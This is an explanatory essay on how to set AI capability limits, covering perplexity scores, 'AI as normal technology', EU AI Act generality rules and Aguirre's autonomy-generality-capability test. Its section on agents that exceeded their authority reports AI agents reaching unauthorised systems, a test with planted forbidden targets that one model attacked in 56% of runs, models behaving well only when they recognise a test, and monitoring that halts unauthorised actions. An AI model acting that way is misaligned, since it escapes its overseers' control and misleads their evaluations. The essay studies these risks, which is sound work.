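Mint's *Explained* sets out several problems with perplexity that Pachocki acknowledges. Companies test on different texts. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of what people write can't be predicted. And step-by-step reasoning, which makes models far more capable, doesn't lower their perplexity.

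A limit based on perplexity alone would not account for improvements that come from better memory and tools or from more agents working together. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, Astra did far better in one set-up than in the other, though its perplexity as a base model was the same in both.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove accuracy, and that Microsoft's AI chief says different laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its own internal code. Pachocki didn't propose a first limit or a date for one.

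A more basic objection applies to every general score. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that tests can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better. On a test where lower scores are better, a drop from 0.80 to 0.75 might mean a small improvement in ability, and the next drop of the same size a very large one. This makes it hard for a company to choose a limit, because it can't tell how far its model is from danger. Once the limit is chosen, the company can still enforce it, because that only requires knowing which side of the limit a model is on.

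*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports perplexity as one measure among several, which seems the best use for it. A sharp fall in perplexity would be a good reason to stop and test a model for many things, including some nobody has tested for before. It wouldn't show what the model can do, so developers would still need specific tests before choosing safeguards.

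### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AGI and specific capabilities both get too much attention. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to reorganise their work around those products, which is the slow step. Factories gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, and gained much more after owners rebuilt them around many small motors and retrained the workers.

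If this is right, nothing dramatic has to happen when a laboratory builds a system that meets some definition of AGI. Companies would still have to test it, insure it, fit it into their procedures and decide what it may do unsupervised. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. A highly capable system has little power if nobody gives it money, passwords or authority, so people can control its effects by controlling its access to them.

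They also think that developers often can't build safety into a model, because the model has too little information about how people will use its output. It may write the same persuasive email for a shop and for a fraudster. A mail filter is better able to stop the fraud because it can check the sender, the link and ten thousand similar messages. They therefore want most effort to go into stronger defences throughout society. They oppose keeping advanced AI in the hands of a few companies because that concentrates power and leaves everyone dependent on those companies' security.

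Part of OpenAI's response to Astra fits this advice. The company is reporting the two unknown flaws from its V8 test to the people who maintain the software, and it plans to give defenders wider access than the public. Once the maintainers repair a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against the software's users, with or without Astra.

But slow adoption is less reassuring when the risk is an attack. A hospital that takes five years to adopt an AI assistant may also take five years to replace its old software, while a criminal group can use a new hacking tool the day it gets one, without retraining staff or asking an insurer. The delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe protect people from sudden changes at work, but may also leave them exposed for longer to attacks that use Astra's skills. Limits on the model can give defenders time to repair their systems, and for a Critical model that time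 is worth some inconvenience to ordinary users.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

During 2026, AI agents in tests and training runs several times reached outside computer systems that nobody had authorised them to use.

People who worry about losing control of AI anticipated this best. They had argued for years that an agent given a goal might pursue it by means its owners never approved, and Carlsmith's report is one careful version of that argument. But they usually had in mind systems that understood the world and their own position in it much better than these agents did. These agents needed only some hacking skill, a hard task and enough freedom to keep trying. Their behaviour supports the argument about control, but it doesn't show that it was right to wait for AGI.

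The thresholds for specific capabilities covered hacking skill, but not the model's tendency to use it against the wrong target. Capability tests measure what a model can do when asked. OpenAI now treats misuse by customers and unauthorised action by the model as separate dangers, each with its own safeguards.

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach would have led to many of the fixes OpenAI made after the incidents. The company improved its network controls, its monitoring and the isolation of its training systems. These are standard precautions for running any untrusted software. But slow adoption gave no protection, because the agents caused the trouble before any customer was involved.

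OpenAI then tested directly whether its models would attack forbidden targets when given the chance. It took the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems, so a model could attack those instead of doing its assignment. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra is the better hacker, so neither a general score nor a cybersecurity score would have predicted that Sol would behave worse.

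The result is encouraging, though OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about. Pachocki expects models to get better at noticing when they are being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only for that reason. Developers therefore need to keep monitoring their models in real work. OpenAI monitors Astra with software that checks the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stops activity that looks unauthorised.

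### Why some laws need an idea of generality

Governments would find it difficult to regulate AI without any concept of general AI, even if specific thresholds, monitoring and ordinary security provide most of the protection. The EU's AI Act, for example, has rules for general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The legislators couldn't list every use of such a model in advance, so they put duties on its developer, including documentation. Stricter duties, such as testing for serious risks, apply to the most capable general-purpose models.

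The Act doesn't require anyone to recognise AGI, and a model can count as general-purpose while being worse than people at everything. Because breadth is hard to measure, officials rely partly on how much computing a model's training used. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify even above that threshold, because its task is too narrow. Above 10^25 calculations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the stricter class.

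This is a workable compromise for rules about documentation and testing. A mistake near the line means a company does some unnecessary paperwork or skips some useful paperwork. The line matters far more to people who want to ban whatever falls on one side of it.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for doing so. The statement supports useful AI tools and describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This description makes clear what the signatories fear, but an inspector could use it as a legal test only on a finished system, which the ban is meant to prevent anyone from building.

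Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, draws the line in more detail in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He considers a system most dangerous when it is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at once, and he would give developers much more freedom to build systems that lack at least one of these properties. The test works well on some of the systems and designs discussed earlier.

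| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No | Yes |
| A program that trades shares by itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| A general agent built on Astra | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Aguirre's test is better than a simple division between narrow and general AI because it distinguishes an adviser from an agent with the same knowledge, and the two pose different risks. It also doesn't require a system to match people at everything. Astra would count as general despite its gaps, so a developer couldn't escape the rules by leaving a model weak at one skill, such as poetry.

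Autonomy is harder to assess because it depends on how people use the model. Astra is an adviser in a chat window, but the same model becomes an agent when someone connects it to a web browser, a bank account and a program that keeps restarting it. If a regulator classifies the model as an adviser, they will miss what customers do with it. Classifying it as an agent will restrict millions of people who only want advice.

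Aguirre adds hard limits on computing of 10^27 calculations to train a model and 10^20 per second to run it. An inspector can check these before a system exists by counting chips and measuring electricity, so enforcing a ban would in practice rely on them for the most part. But the limits measure size rather than generality, so a very large weather model might need an exemption, and a small general model might fall within the limits even though a ban should cover it.

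The limits would also weaken as training became more efficient. Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher who thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from more efficient use of computing. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, a model that once needed 10^27 calculations would need about 3 × 10^25 after five years, well under the limit. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more companies with harmless products. A limit on perplexity would avoid this problem, since more efficient training wouldn't help a company stay under it, but someone would have to give every laboratory's models the same test. OpenAI's November proposal leaves open how governments would be involved and who would enforce the limits.

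Another problem with exempting narrow systems is that bounded services can be combined into an agent. Separate programs for hacking, persuasion and trading could each stay below the computing limit and pass Aguirre's test as narrow, but the combination might not. A regulator could inspect the connections between the programs only after someone had made them.
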